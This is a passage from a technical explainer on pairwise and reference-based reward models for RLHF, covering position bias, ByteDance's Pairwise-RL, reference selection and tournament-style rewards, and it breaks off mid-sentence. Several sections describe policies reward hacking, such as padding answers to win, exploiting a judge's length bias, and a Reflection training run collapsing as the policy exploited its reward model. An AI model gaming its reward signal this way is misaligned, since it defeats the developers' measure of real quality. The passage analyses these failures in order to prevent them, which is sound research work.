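| Reasoning, then verdict | mK(K − 1) | 56m | 2mK | 16m |

After its K calls, the embedding model must also combine the vectors for every pair, which takes only a few multiplications. The computation per call also varies greatly between models. PairRM is tiny, and a yes/no model outputs a single token, while the long-reasoning model of Hong and colleagues generated about 1,800 tokens per verdict on one benchmark. At that length, comparing every pair of eight answers in both orders would take about 100,000 tokens per prompt, even with m = 1.

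Song, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IRPM*, measured this burden during training. Their reward model, which reasons about one answer at a time and then scores it, took 210 seconds per training step, compared with 560 for a pairwise reasoning model.

Developers can skip some comparisons. Jiang and colleagues describe a single pass that needs only K − 1 comparisons for K answers. It compares the current best answer with the next one and keeps the better of the two. This finds a winner but doesn't give the other answers a usable reward. It also handles cycles poorly. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, whichever answer enters last wins.

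### How ByteDance trained its comparison model

*A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (Xu, Zuo and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese technology company ByteDance, describes Pairwise-RL, a method that uses a yes/no model to compare two answers. The model receives a question q, the two answers and, if the prompt needs special criteria, a rule R. The input ends with a question about whether one answer is better than the other and an instruction to reply yes or no. Training raises the probability of the reply that matches the human label by minimizing cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of that probability.

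Position bias comes partly from a language model's structure. Models that write text from left to right can use the first answer when processing the second, but not the reverse, and they also encode each word's position. Shuffling the order during training, as Jiang and colleagues did with PairRM, keeps the model from learning to favor one position because the better answer appears there more often, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will prefer the same answer in both orders.

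The ByteDance team therefore turned each human comparison into two training examples, one in each order, and put both in the same batch. They added a penalty for disagreement between the two:

penalty = 0.1 × average of [p(yes | y first) − p(no | y* first)]².

Here y is the answer under evaluation and y* is the answer it has to beat. The model judges whether the first answer is better, so "yes" favours y when y comes first, and "no" favours y when y* comes first. A model without position bias would give these two replies the same probability. The team trained the model on 261,760 human-labelled comparisons with sequences of up to 16,000 tokens.

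When the model later serves as a reward, it answers both versions of the question, and the reward is the average:

r(y | y*, q) = ½ [p(yes | y first) + p(no | y* first)].

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.80 with y first and "no" a probability of 0.60 with y* first, the reward for y is (0.80 + 0.60)/2 = 0.70. The reward for y* from the same two calls is (0.20 + 0.40)/2 = 0.30, so the two rewards add up to 1. If y and y* are identical, both orders produce the same text, so "yes" gets the same probability p each time and the reward is (p + 1 − p)/2 = 0.5, however biased the model is. This requires the probabilities of "yes" and "no" to add up to 1, so a developer should rescale them if the model gives some probability to other tokens.

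In the example, the penalty for the disagreement of 0.20 is only 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.004, while the average cross-entropy of the two replies is about 0.37 if y is the human choice. Xu, Zuo and colleagues kept the weight low to preserve some difference between the positions, and most of the correction comes from the averaging.

If the model has position bias, averaging its probabilities over the two orders pulls the reward towards 0.5 and makes real leads look smaller. This effect doesn't show up when the answers are identical, because their average is 0.5 anyway. For example, suppose that without position bias a model's log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), would favour y by 2, a probability of 0.88. A bias of 2 towards the first position makes the log-odds 4 in one order and 0 in the other. The probabilities are then 0.98 and 0.50, which average only 0.74. Averaging the log-odds before applying σ would recover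 0.88 in this case, and identical answers would still tie.

An average of 0.5 is also ambiguous. It can come from 0.50 in both orders, which is a tie, or from 0.95 in one order and 0.05 in the other, which means the preference reversed when the order changed. *Large Language Models are Effective Text Rankers with Pairwise Ranking Prompting* (2023), which ranks documents by having a language model compare pairs of them, treats the second case as a tie too. That is reasonable for a ranking, but a developer checking a reward model should store both numbers.

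A later report on a small general-purpose language model, *Nanbeige4.1-3B* (2026), applies the squared penalty to the predicted difference in reward instead of the probability. If the two orders give log-odds of 4 and 7, both probabilities are above 0.98 and the ByteDance penalty is almost zero, but a penalty on the reward difference is still large.

### Accuracy against a scalar model

The ByteDance team compared its pairwise model with a scalar one on three test sets. The numbers are the share of pairs on which each model agreed with the label.

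| Test set | Pairwise, one order | Pairwise, other order | Pairwise, averaged | Scalar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In distribution | 0.683 | 0.684 | 0.695 | 0.658 |
| Out of distribution | 0.744 | 0.705 | 0.744 | 0.709 |
| RewardBench | 0.895 | 0.902 | 0.910 | comparable |

The pairwise model leads by 3.7 points on the in-distribution set, ByteDance's own Chinese data, and by 3.5 points on the out-of-distribution set, which consists of outside prompts labelled under the company's rules. This is evidence that the model is more accurate, but not that it generalises better, since its lead doesn't grow on unfamiliar data. On RewardBench, an easier test, the two models are about level.

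Averaging the two orders added about one point over the better order in distribution and on RewardBench. It added nothing out of distribution, where one order alone scored 0.744 and the other scored 0.705, slightly below the scalar model. A developer who used only one order to halve the computation could therefore lose the entire advantage over the scalar model. The first two rows use ByteDance's internal data, so nobody outside the company can check them.

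### Whether pairwise models generalise better

Wang, Gan and colleagues found a clearer split when they trained a scalar model and a pairwise "A or B" model on the same comparisons, once with 400,000 of them and once with 40,000. The scalar model was more accurate on new pairs from the same source, and the pairwise model was more accurate on RewardBench. The researchers suggest that a strong language model easily overfits when it only has to map an answer to a number, and that reading two answers and an instruction makes the task varied enough to prevent this. They call their test of the two models preliminary, and it changes two things at once, because the pairwise model reads both answers and also keeps the language model's own way of producing output.

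Adding reasoning changes a third. Hong and colleagues trained all their models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the same 6,000 comparisons, so their results are easier to interpret. The training data comes from HelpSteer2. HelpSteer3 is a harder successor, and RM-Bench tests whether a model notices subtle errors and ignores style. The figures are percentages of correct verdicts.

| Reward model | HelpSteer2 | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
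|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 75.6 | 71.9 | 78.1 | 68.3 |
| Pairwise, short machine-written reasoning | 76.1 | 72.0 | 78.3 | 67.5 |
| Pairwise, long reasoning | 81.5 | 73.3 | 86.4 | 75.1 |

When the model used short reasoning, reading both answers together brought almost no benefit on any of the four tests. Human-written explanations helped more, raising accuracy to 81.0% on HelpSteer2 and 80.8% on RewardBench, but the model trained on them still scored slightly below the scalar model on RM-Bench. The large gains on unfamiliar data came with long reasoning.

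A model can also reason about a single answer without comparing it to another. Song and colleagues trained three 32-billion-parameter models on the same 21,000 human comparisons and averaged their accuracy on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, a set of 350 difficult pairs. The scalar model scored 71.6%, the pairwise reasoning model 77.7% and the single-answer reasoning model 77.1%. The pairwise model scored 4.7 points higher than the single-answer reasoning model on RM-Bench and 3.5 points lower on JudgeBench. On this evidence, most of the improvement usually credited to pairwise reasoning models comes from the reasoning. A developer whose preference data contain no stable cycles could get most of that improvement from a reasoning model that scores one answer at a time, with far fewer calls.

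There is also evidence that comparing answers makes some errors worse. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tested language-model judges on answers with added features that appeal to the judge without improving the answer. Pairwise preferences flipped in about 35% of cases, against 9% for absolute scores. Some of this gap may come from the response format. When two answers are close, a small change in their appeal can change which one the judge picks, while a coarse score may stay the same. But *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) also found that direct comparison, where superficial differences are easy to see, strengthens language-model judges' preference for long answers and an authoritative tone.

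Jeong and colleagues tried a compromise in which the judge analyses each answer separately before comparing them. This improved results on a benchmark designed to mislead judges and beat separate scoring on a standard one. Both studies used prompted judges, not reward models trained on human comparisons, and training may remove some of the weakness. The RM-Bench figures are no evidence that it removes all of it, since the pairwise models with short reasoning did no better than the scalar model on that benchmark, which partly tests resistance to style.

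The case for a pairwise model is therefore narrower than its benchmark scores suggest. It is strongest when preferences form stable cycles, or when a test on the developer's own data shows that the pairwise model outperforms a scalar model given the same amount of reasoning.

### Tests before the model becomes a reward

Accuracy depends only on which side of 0.5 the model's output falls, but the policy will train on the number itself, so an accurate model can still be a bad reward. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, recommends checking reward models for calibration and downstream behaviour as well as accuracy on held-out comparisons. Four checks are practical to run before training the policy, ideally on answers sampled from that policy.

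To test order consistency, a developer can run every test pair in both orders and record two gaps between p(yes | y first) and p(no | y* first). The average signed gap measures a general preference for one position. The average absolute gap also detects preferences that cancel out in the signed average, as when a model favours the first answer on some prompts and the second on others. The share of pairs whose winner changes with the order is less informative by itself, because close pairs flip easily. A flip between 0.52 and 0.48 does little harm, but one between 0.9 and 0.2 means that the averaged reward is mostly an artefact. The embedding model always passes this test because of its design, so the result is uninformative for that model.

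If the model is calibrated, people should prefer an answer in about 70% of the pairs where the model gives it about a 0.7 chance of winning. To check this, the developer sorts held-out pairs by the averaged output, divides them into groups, and compares each group's average with how often people preferred that answer. With 400 pairs in a group, the standard error at 70% is 2.3 percentage points. The assignment of y and y* must be random, or the labels will reveal which answer people preferred.

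Overconfidence distorts the reward even if the model always picks the better answer. Suppose the model outputs 0.95 where only 70% of people agree. Its log-odds are then about 3.5 times too large, and two answers with log-odds of 3 and 4 against the same opponent get rewards of 0.95 and 0.98, a difference of 0.03. Dividing the log-odds by 3.5 gives 0.70 and 0.76, which doubles the difference. This correction never changes the order of answers against one opponent, but it can change it when the reward is averaged over several opponents.

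Some training methods deliberately miscalibrate a model. Wang, Gan and colleagues use label smoothing, which changes the chosen answer's label from 1 to 0.9 and the other answer's label from 0 to 0.1. If people prefer an answer with probability q, a model that fits the smoothed labels perfectly outputs 0.1 + 0.8q, so a true 0.70 becomes 0.66 and unanimous approval becomes 0.90. Smoothing improved accuracy in their experiments, and a developer who needs the true probabilities can reverse the formula.

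Calibration alone isn't a sufficient test, because a model that always outputs 0.5 is perfectly calibrated when the answers in each pair are in random order. Measures such as average cross-entropy on held-out pairs penalise both overconfidence and failure to distinguish between answers. An output of 0.7 could mean that 70% of people prefer y, or that everyone agrees and the model is 70% sure that they prefer y. Distinguishing these cases requires several annotators per pair, because a single person's choice is consistent with both.

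Paraphrases can test whether the reward treats equally good answers as ties. Identical answers can't, because they always score exactly 0.5 after averaging. The developer rewrites an answer without changing its content, has people confirm on a sample that neither version is better, and measures how far the reward strays from 0.5. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) suggests that the reward may stray. In that paper, two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, gave paired answers scores that differed on average by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10. When they had to choose, they still picked winners, and the winners often changed when the comparison was repeated.

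How much rewards can acceptably differ between paraphrases depends on how much they differ between the policy's sampled answers. If the typical difference is 0.10 for paraphrases and 0.12 for sampled answers, most of the signal reflects wording. GRPO's normalisation would then amplify these wording differences.

To test whether the model relies too much on length, the developer can pad an answer with sentences that repeat what it already contains. The padded version should score no higher than 0.5 against the original. This is a better test than checking whether reward correlates with length, because people sometimes prefer longer answers for good reasons. On natural pairs, the developer can compare the model's accuracy when annotators chose the longer answer with its accuracy when they chose the shorter one. A model that gets 80% of the first kind right and 55% of the second is relying too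 much on length.

Extra training against such cues may help only a little. In *FairJudge*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a judge on examples in which order, length or formatting changed but the meaning didn't. Leaving out this stage lowered the judge's agreement with human annotators from 76.8% to 75.7%. The skew-symmetric design rules out position bias but doesn't protect against length bias. In one of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the policy trained with the 8-billion-parameter embedding model averaged 3,249 tokens per answer, compared with 1,969 with the Bradley–Terry model.

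## Using a fixed reference answer as the opponent

The simplest opponent is a fixed reference answer y*, which the developer stores for each prompt x before training. The policy's reward is P(y ≻ y* | x), the chance that its new answer y beats y*. As long as the reward model stays the same, the developer can read the training curve as a win rate against a known set of answers.

A fixed opponent also gives each answer a single reward, so cyclic preferences can't make training cycle. But the policy learns only to beat y*. If A beats B, B beats C, C beats A and the stored answer y* is B, training will favour A, and the reward will not reflect that A loses to C.

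### Why the signal fades

If an answer beats the reference with probability p, a small improvement δ in its log-odds raises the reward by about p(1 − p)δ. That is 0.25δ for an even match and 0.01δ at p = 0.99. If the judge returns only a win or a loss, GRPO learns nothing from a group of eight wins, because it learns from differences in reward within a group. The table shows both effects, treating the eight verdicts as independent.

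| Chance of beating the reference | Reward gained per unit of log-odds | Groups of eight with identical verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 1% |
| 0.75 | 0.19 | 10% |
| 0.90 | 0.09 | 43% |
| 0.97 | 0.03 | 78% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 92% |

The figures for p and 1 − p are the same, so a reference that the policy almost never beats is as uninformative as one it almost always beats.

Xu, Zuo and colleagues, the ByteDance team behind Pairwise-RL, consider this fading useful. Closely matched prompts get the most weight in each update, and prompts that the policy already wins get little, so it gains less by piling on features that the reward model overrates. Their appendix adds a bound. To a second-order approximation, the KL divergence between the policies before and after one update is at most

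½ α² · (average of A²) · (Tr F)²,

where α is the learning rate, A is the advantage and Tr F measures how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to its parameters. Shrinking the largest advantages lowers this ceiling. But the bound covers a single plain gradient step, so it doesn't limit how far the policy drifts over thousands of steps. Optimisers such as Adam also rescale the gradient, so if every prompt saturates at once, the steps needn't shrink much.

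Saturation can also stop learning. Once the policy wins 97% of the time on every prompt, the remaining signal may be mostly judge error, even if the policy still has plenty to learn. Suppose all the policy's answers are better than the reference, but the judge gives a wrong verdict 5% of the time. About a third of groups of eight will then contain a false loss. In a group with one loss, GRPO gives the losing answer an advantage of −2.65 and each winner +0.38, so the update strongly lowers the probability of a good answer. Random errors cancel out over many groups and only add noise, but the policy will learn any pattern in the errors.

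### Pairwise-RL's policy training

Pairwise-RL uses PPO to maximise

average of P(y ≻ y* | x) − β · KL(π ‖ μ),

where μ is the starting model. The probability comes from the yes/no comparison model, averaged over both orders. Xu, Zuo and colleagues call y* the "ground truth", but it is the best of several answers sampled from the starting model, so the method needs no human-written references. They also expect the comparison model to be more reliable when both answers come from similar distributions.

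They set β to only 0.001 because they found that the policy could move far from its starting model without reward hacking. With a penalty this small, saturation hardly affects the objective's optimal solution. At this value, the small difference in reward between score leads of 4 and 8 multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer by about 46 million, compared with 1.2 at β = 0.1. Any restraint must therefore come from the small updates that saturated prompts produce during a limited training run.

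PPO's critic, or value model, has to predict a reward that depends partly on the reference answer y*, which the policy can't read. If the critic can't read y* either, it has to predict the reward without knowing how good the opposing answer is. Xu, Zuo and colleagues worry that a critic that can read y* will base its predictions on different information from the policy's choices, and that it may steer the policy towards continuations the policy would hardly ever sample.

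This second worry seems overstated. The critic only has to predict how the policy's own continuation will score against y*, and giving the critic the reference doesn't change what the policy generates. An accurate prediction is a legitimate baseline because it doesn't depend on the next token the policy samples.

The team tried both versions on a smaller model. The critic that read the reference gave better results in five of six categories, by 2.3 to 3.1 points, and trailed by 0.4 in instruction following. The comparison is not quite fair to the other version, though. To train a critic without the reference, the team first fitted a scalar model r_p by minimising

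[P(y ≻ y* | x) − (r_p(y) − r_p(y*))]²,

then trained the critic on r_p(y). For two identical answers the probability is 0.5 but the score difference is 0, so this formula can't fit both directions of a comparison. The policy's advantages also combined the pairwise reward with a critic trained on a different scale. The team attributes the poor result to losses in the distillation. A critic trained directly on the pairwise reward, without reading y*, would have been a cleaner test.

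### Comparison with ordinary PPO

The main experiment trained a 70-billion-parameter ByteDance model with ordinary PPO and with Pairwise-RL.

| Test | Ordinary PPO | Pairwise-RL |
|---|---|---|
| Internal tests, overall | 50.9 | 52.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 74.1 | 74.9 |
| C-Eval (Chinese exams) | 88.3 | 88.4 |
| KOR-Bench (reasoning with unfamiliar rules) | 50.2 | 54.2 |
| BBH (mixed reasoning) | 90.5 | 90.0 |
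| MATH | 82.5 | 82.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 47.4 | 45.9 |
| IFEval (instruction following) | 84.3 | 86.7 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 52.1 | 55.1 |

On the internal tests, scores rose most in language tasks (3.0 points), long texts (2.5) and reasoning (2.4), but fell by 0.4 points in science and maths. On the external tests, they rose clearly on three, changed little on four and fell by 1.5 points in programming. The tables give no error margins, so the smaller differences may be noise.

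A larger problem is that the reward model and the objective changed together. Ordinary PPO maximised the raw score of a scalar model, while Pairwise-RL maximised a win probability from a more accurate comparison model, with a critic that read an extra answer. The experiments lack a PPO run that uses σ(r(y) − r(y*)) from the scalar model as its reward. Xu, Zuo and colleagues include this reward when they define the objective but report no results for it. If it had matched Pairwise-RL, the comparison model would have been unnecessary. The weak KL penalty may also have favoured Pairwise-RL. They justify it by the robustness of the pairwise model, but their description suggests that the scalar run used the same setting.

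Xu, Zuo and colleagues attribute the gains in instruction following and language to better judgements, and the gains in reasoning to less reward hacking. The benchmark scores are consistent with both explanations but aren't enough to tell them apart.

### How good the reference should be

The ByteDance team also varied the reference on the smaller model. It sampled n answers per prompt from the starting model and stored the one that a scalar reward model scored highest (or lowest, in one run). It then trained a policy against each set of stored answers.

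| Stored reference | Overall | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Worst of 5 | 40.1 | 40.6 |
| One sampled answer | 39.2 | 37.4 |
| Best of 5 | 40.7 | 41.0 |
| Best of 10 | 41.1 | 40.3 |
| Best of 15 | 41.4 | 42.9 |
| Best of 30 | 41.7 | 43.3 |
| Best of 40 | 41.3 | 40.4 |
| Best of 50 | 41.2 | 39.9 |

Against a good reference, the policy can go from losing to winning, but against a poor one it already wins and can only win by more. More surprisingly, using the worst of five samples as the reference worked better than using a single sample. Xu, Zuo and colleagues attribute this to stability. A single sample may be excellent for one prompt and terrible for the next, so the same reward reflects different levels of quality on different prompts. This makes statistical sense, because if quality follows a bell curve, the worst or best of five varies only about two-thirds as much as a single sample.

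The team blames the decline after 30 candidates on the scalar model that picks the references. The more answers it can choose from, the more likely it is that the one it scores highest is overrated. This is reward hacking in the selection of the opponent. But the drop from 41.7 to 41.2 is small and comes mostly from reasoning, where the score also dipped between 5 and 10. Maths rose from 37.3 to 38.2 over the same range. Noise or references that are too hard to beat could also explain the decline.

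The finding that one random sample is a poor reference is better supported than the finding that the best of 30 is optimal. Even a perfect selector would gain little from more than 30 samples. If answer quality follows a bell curve, the expected best of 30 is 2.04 standard deviations above the mean, and drawing 50, two-thirds more, raises that only to 2.25.

### Storing several references

Storing several references makes the reward less dependent on any one of them. Fu and colleagues average σ(r(y) − r(y*)) over M references, which keeps the reward informative over a wider range of scores if the references differ in quality. For example, if two references score 0 and 4 and the policy's answer scores 4, the slope of the reward against the weaker reference alone is 0.018. With both references, the reward is (0.982 + 0.5)/2 = 0.741 and the slope is 0.134, over seven times as steep. Extra references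 add almost no computation for a scalar model, since their scores can be stored, but a model that reads both answers together has to compare each new answer with every reference.

In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) count wins instead of averaging probabilities. They sample several references from a fixed policy, have a reasoning comparison model judge the trained policy's answer against each one, and make the reward proportional to the number of references the answer beats. With an 8-billion-parameter reward model, the trained policy scored 39.4% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 35.8% when the reward was the probability of the verdict token. Taking a majority of eight verdicts per comparison raised the score to 41.3%. As they argue, part of the gain probably comes from no longer using the verdict token's probability, which gets close to 0 or 1 once the model has reasoned. But the baseline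 used only one opponent, from the current policy, so the number and source of the opponents changed as well.

Most of the benefit came from the first 8 to 16 references. With 256, performance levelled off or fell slightly, perhaps because so many samples from one policy repeat each other. A developer with a small budget would probably gain more from varying the quality and source of a few references than from adding samples from the same model.

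### Use in released models

Developers adopted these rewards partly because they train one model on several kinds of task at once. A program that checks a maths answer returns a reward on a fixed scale, whereas a scalar reward model can occasionally produce scores far outside its usual range. *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025), from ByteDance, describes a reasoning model trained on both checkable and open-ended tasks. For open-ended prompts, the reward was the probability of "yes" or "no" from a pairwise model. The team reports steadier training, especially when the two kinds of task are mixed, and suggests that the pairwise model produces fewer outliers, so its rewards conflict less with the checker's. The paper gives no figures for this effect, and its description of the reward doesn't identify the opponent.

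ByteDance also dropped open-ended prompts whose reward had risen beyond a threshold during an earlier model's training. In offline tests, over-optimising such prompts had made the policy stop exploring too early and lowered performance.

For *MiniMax-M1* (2025), the Chinese company MiniMax collected answers from its own and outside models, then chose a reference for each open-ended prompt by Swiss-round scoring, a tournament format that matches entrants with similar records. The policy earned 1 if its answer was better than the reference, 0 if it was similar and −1 if it was worse. The judge favoured long answers, and varied training data and adversarial examples often failed to stop this bias from affecting reinforcement learning. MiniMax therefore monitored length during training and recalibrated the judge whenever answers grew longer without getting better.

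In *Nanbeige4.1-3B*, the reward depends only on whether the answer beats the reference. This pairwise stage followed training with a scalar reward and raised the score on Arena-Hard V2, a set of difficult user requests, from 66.6 to 73.8. The programming score fell slightly, from 66.0 to 65.6. Some of the gain on Arena-Hard V2 may be due to the extra training rather than the pairwise reward.

*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), from StepFun, uses a comparison model that reasons before it outputs a confidence score. The trainer converts this score into a Bradley–Terry win rate against a fixed reference. A length penalty lowers the confidence score, so it affects the reward only through the win rate. Answers with fabricated citations, overconfident claims or inconsistent language get zero, however good the rest is. A second model, MetaRM, lowers the comparison model's own training reward when it reaches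 the right verdict through bad reasoning. In a test of 200 training steps, adding MetaRM improved every benchmark by 0.5 to 3%.

The effect of a length penalty depends on whether it is subtracted before or after the confidence score is converted to a probability. Suppose the score works like log-odds and the penalty is 1. Subtracting the penalty from the score lowers the win probability from 0.50 to 0.27 for an answer that would have tied the reference, but only from 0.998 to 0.993 for an answer with a score of 6. An answer that already wins easily can therefore grow longer with almost no loss of reward. Subtracting the penalty from the final reward instead lowers the reward by the same amount for both answers. Once the win rate saturates, the penalty becomes the main influence on the policy, which shortens its answers until it starts to lose.

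The US company Reflection chose subtraction for Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the most detailed account of how references fail. References from weak models were saturated from the start, and those from mid-sized models by the end of training. Reflection generated candidates with several models, ranked the models in a fixed order, and kept the first candidate that passed checks for factual accuracy and outdated information. It dropped the 2.6% of prompts for which no candidate passed.

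Reflection's judge compared each answer with the reference and chose one of five levels, which the trainer mapped to rewards between 0 and 1. Scoring answers separately had squeezed each group's rewards into about a quarter of the range, whereas a reward based on the judge's preference logits gave nearly the maximum for tiny or non-existent improvements. To avoid a second comparison with the order reversed, Reflection kept the policy's answer and the reference in the same order throughout each prompt's group. A constant position bias then raises or lowers all the group's rewards equally and disappears when GRPO subtracts the mean. The cancellation is imperfect near the ends of the scale, where some rewards can't move any further.

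Even so, the score of Reflection's first recipe in the company's internal evaluation peaked early, then collapsed as the policy exploited the reward model. A second recipe, with stronger judges and references, levelled off early. Only the third, which also fixed specific exploits, kept improving. It included two graders that lowered the reward for unnecessary follow-up questions and for asking for clarification instead of answering. The predicted win rate for Beam against a larger model, GLM-5.2, was 56.5%, and human raters put it at 56.3%, so the evaluation remained close to human judgement.

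### Choosing, auditing and refreshing references

To choose references, a developer can sample eight or sixteen answers per prompt from the starting policy and compare them with each candidate reference. A sensible choice is a reference that the policy beats sometimes but less than half the time. The spread of rewards within each group of sampled answers is also informative. Reflection modelled the speed at which reward rises under GRPO as proportional to this spread. With one constant fitted on a single run, this formula predicted the gains in 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79, compared with only 0.46 for the highest reward reachable by repeated sampling.

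The model that selects the references should not also supply the reward, because any flaw in it would then affect both sides of the comparison. References also need a factual check. A correct answer may lose for contradicting a false claim in the reference if the judge treats that claim as true, and mediocre answers may win just by avoiding the error if the judge detects it.

It helps to start an audit by reading the prompts that the policy always wins or always loses. For the rest, it helps to compare win rates against the training references and a second set kept out of training. If the win rate rises only against the training references, the policy has learned to beat those particular answers. Length is worth checking separately, because if the judge favours long answers, the policy can easily beat unusually short references by padding.

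References also need replacing as the policy improves. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) describes the same problem in maths training with checkable answers, where 443 more prompts had become saturated by step 80. *Writing-RL* (Lei, Li et al., 2025) builds replacement into training. It ranks several models' answers to each writing prompt, starts with the worst as the reference, and moves to the next as soon as the policy wins. A single win is weak evidence that the policy has outgrown a reference, because a policy that wins only 30% of the time has an 83% chance of winning at least once in five attempts. The algorithm also never moves back to an easier reference. It would be safer to wait for a win rate of about 0.9, pooled over several visits to the prompt, because an estimate from only 16 verdicts has a standard error of 0.075.

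Before replacing a reference, the developer should have people check some of the wins. If they agree that the policy's answers are better, a stronger reference will restore the signal. If they disagree, the policy is exploiting the judge, and the developer should fix the reward model first. A stronger reference would make things worse by moving the exploit back to the steep part of the curve, where it earns more reward. Reflection collected new human comparisons every two weeks, on 200 to 300 prompts, using answers from the latest checkpoints. People's priorities shifted as the model improved. Coverage mattered most for the early checkpoints, but staying focused mattered more later, so a judge calibrated only on early answers would have kept rewarding thoroughness too heavily.

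Each replacement of the reference also lowers the measured win rate without making the policy worse, so the training curve no longer shows progress. Testing the policy against a fixed set of opponents can show it instead. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) avoids maintaining references by taking a temporary opponent from the policy's current group of answers.

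## Using other answers to the same prompt as opponents

GRPO already samples several answers to each prompt, so a trainer can use them as each other's opponents and store no references at all. A comparison model judges the N answers in pairs, and each answer's reward is its average preference probability against the rest:

reward of yᵢ = 1/(N − 1) × the sum of P(yᵢ ≻ yⱼ | x) over all j ≠ i.

If the judge returns only verdicts, an answer's reward is the share of its matches that it wins. Both versions estimate the answer's chance of beating a typical answer from the current policy. The opponents improve along with the policy, so the signal doesn't fade as it does against a fixed reference.

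### How many comparisons to make

When every answer is compared with every other, the number of comparisons grows roughly with the square of the number of answers. *ArenaRL* (2026), which studies five tournament layouts for training agents on open-ended tasks, uses the all-pairs layout mainly as a standard for checking layouts that need fewer comparisons. The table shows how many pairs the judge compares under four schedules. Judging each pair in both orders doubles these numbers.

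| Schedule | Pairs to judge | 8 answers | 16 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | N(N − 1)/2 | 28 | 120 |
| Circle, each answer against the next | N | 8 | 16 |
| One random answer against all the others | N − 1 | 7 | 15 |
| Knockout, repeated M times | M(N − 1) | 7M | 15M |

The circle comes from NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a report on an open-weight language model. The judge compares answer 1 with answer 2, answer 2 with answer 3, and so on until answer 16 meets answer 1. Each answer is shown first once and second once, so a constant position bias affects all of them equally. The drawback is that an answer's score depends partly on which neighbours it happens to get. If the judge were perfect and the score were the number of wins, the eighth-best of 16 answers would win both its matches 27% of the time and lose both 20% of the time.

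*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes the third schedule, in which one randomly chosen answer, the pivot, is compared with each of the others in both orders. This takes few comparisons but gives coarse rewards. If every verdict is a win or a loss and stays the same in both orders, the other answers can earn only two rewards, one for beating the pivot and one for losing to it.

*Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) enters a group of answers in a knockout, where winners advance and losers drop out. It gives an answer one point per win, reshuffles the group, and repeats the tournament M times. A knockout separates the best answer from the second-best more than comparing every pair does. With eight answers and a perfect judge, the best answer earns 3 points per tournament, while the second-best averages only 1.43 because it may meet the best one early. If every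 pair were compared, the best would win 7 matches and the second-best would win 6.

Yang, Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write research reports using web search, with eight answers per prompt. They tested it on Deep Research Bench, a set of long research tasks. The table gives the scores after one and two passes through the training data, and the training time for the first pass.

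| Reward | Judge calls per prompt | Hours | Score, first pass | Score, second pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores, average of five methods | 8 | 11.5 | 39.0 | 39.8 |
| All pairs | 28 | 88.6 | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| One knockout | 7 | 59.7 | 42.4 | 50.2 |
| Two knockouts | 14 | 62.9 | 51.0 | 53.0 |
| Three knockouts | 21 | 67.8 | 52.3 | 47.8 |
| Four knockouts | 28 | 73.1 | 46.3 | 55.0 |

These results favour comparisons over separate scores, although the best of the five separate-score methods reached 50.7 after the second pass, level with comparing all pairs. They are much weaker evidence that knockouts work better than comparing all pairs. A fourth knockout only adds information, yet it lowered the score by 6 points after the first pass and raised it by 7 after the second. Each figure comes from a single training run, so gaps of this size may be mostly noise. The same 72-billion-parameter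 model also judged the answers in training and testing.

Random matching can take more comparisons than judging every pair once. Song and colleagues describe a training set-up in which RRM, a comparison model that reasons before its verdict, compares each of eight answers with four sampled opponents. This takes 32 comparisons, while judging every pair once would take 28.

### How Nemotron's comparisons become a reward

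NVIDIA built its comparison model from a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoning model. The comparison model reads the conversation and two answers, reasons about the answers' strengths and weaknesses, and then outputs three numbers. Two are helpfulness scores from 1 to 5, one for each answer. The third is a ranking score from 1 (the first is far better) to 6 (the second is far better). NVIDIA trained the model with reinforcement learning, lowering its reward by the distance between each number and the label in the training data.

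The policy's reward comes mainly from the helpfulness scores. If the two scores differ, each answer keeps its own, and the ranking has no effect. If they are equal, the ranking score s breaks the tie:

- the first answer's score changes by 3.5 − s
- the second answer's score changes by s − 3.5.

The base reward is the average of an answer's scores from its two matches in the circle.

If both answers score 4 for helpfulness and the ranking score is 2, the tie-break changes their scores to 5.5 and 2.5, a gap of 3. If the comparison model had instead given them 5 and 4, the gap would have been 1, whatever the ranking score. Two answers with equal helpfulness scores can therefore end up further apart than two with different scores.

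The resulting reward is bounded between −1.5 and 7.5, but it is not a win rate. Because helpfulness has a fixed scale, a group's average reward can rise as its answers improve.

In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a later NVIDIA model with the same groups of 16 answers and the same way of combining scores. They went back to having the judge compare all 120 pairs in each group, to ensure a good training signal. With 128 prompts per step, this means 15,360 comparisons per step instead of 2,048. The stage lasted only about 30 steps, so the total was roughly 460,000 comparisons.

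The paper reports no run with the circular schedule, so the benefit of the extra comparisons is unknown. The finished model scored 83.5 on Arena-Hard V2, against 67.7 for Nemotron 3 Nano, but much of its other training also differed.

### Why the reasoning grew

During training with the base reward, Nemotron 3 Nano's responses quickly became longer. Most of the growth was in the reasoning trace, the text the model writes before its final answer. The comparison model receives only the final answer, so a preference for long traces can't explain the growth.

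A more likely explanation is that extra reasoning sometimes improves the answer. When such an answer wins, the update raises the probability of everything the policy wrote, including the long reasoning trace, and the reward doesn't penalize the additional tokens. NVIDIA distinguishes this from reward hacking and compares it to DeepSeek-R1, which also learned to reason for longer. But most of the chat prompts didn't need so much reasoning. Using opponents from the same group also maintains the incentive to reason for longer, because even after every answer has improved this way, one with slightly more reasoning than its rivals may still win.

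NVIDIA responded with a length adjustment that depends on the other responses in the group:

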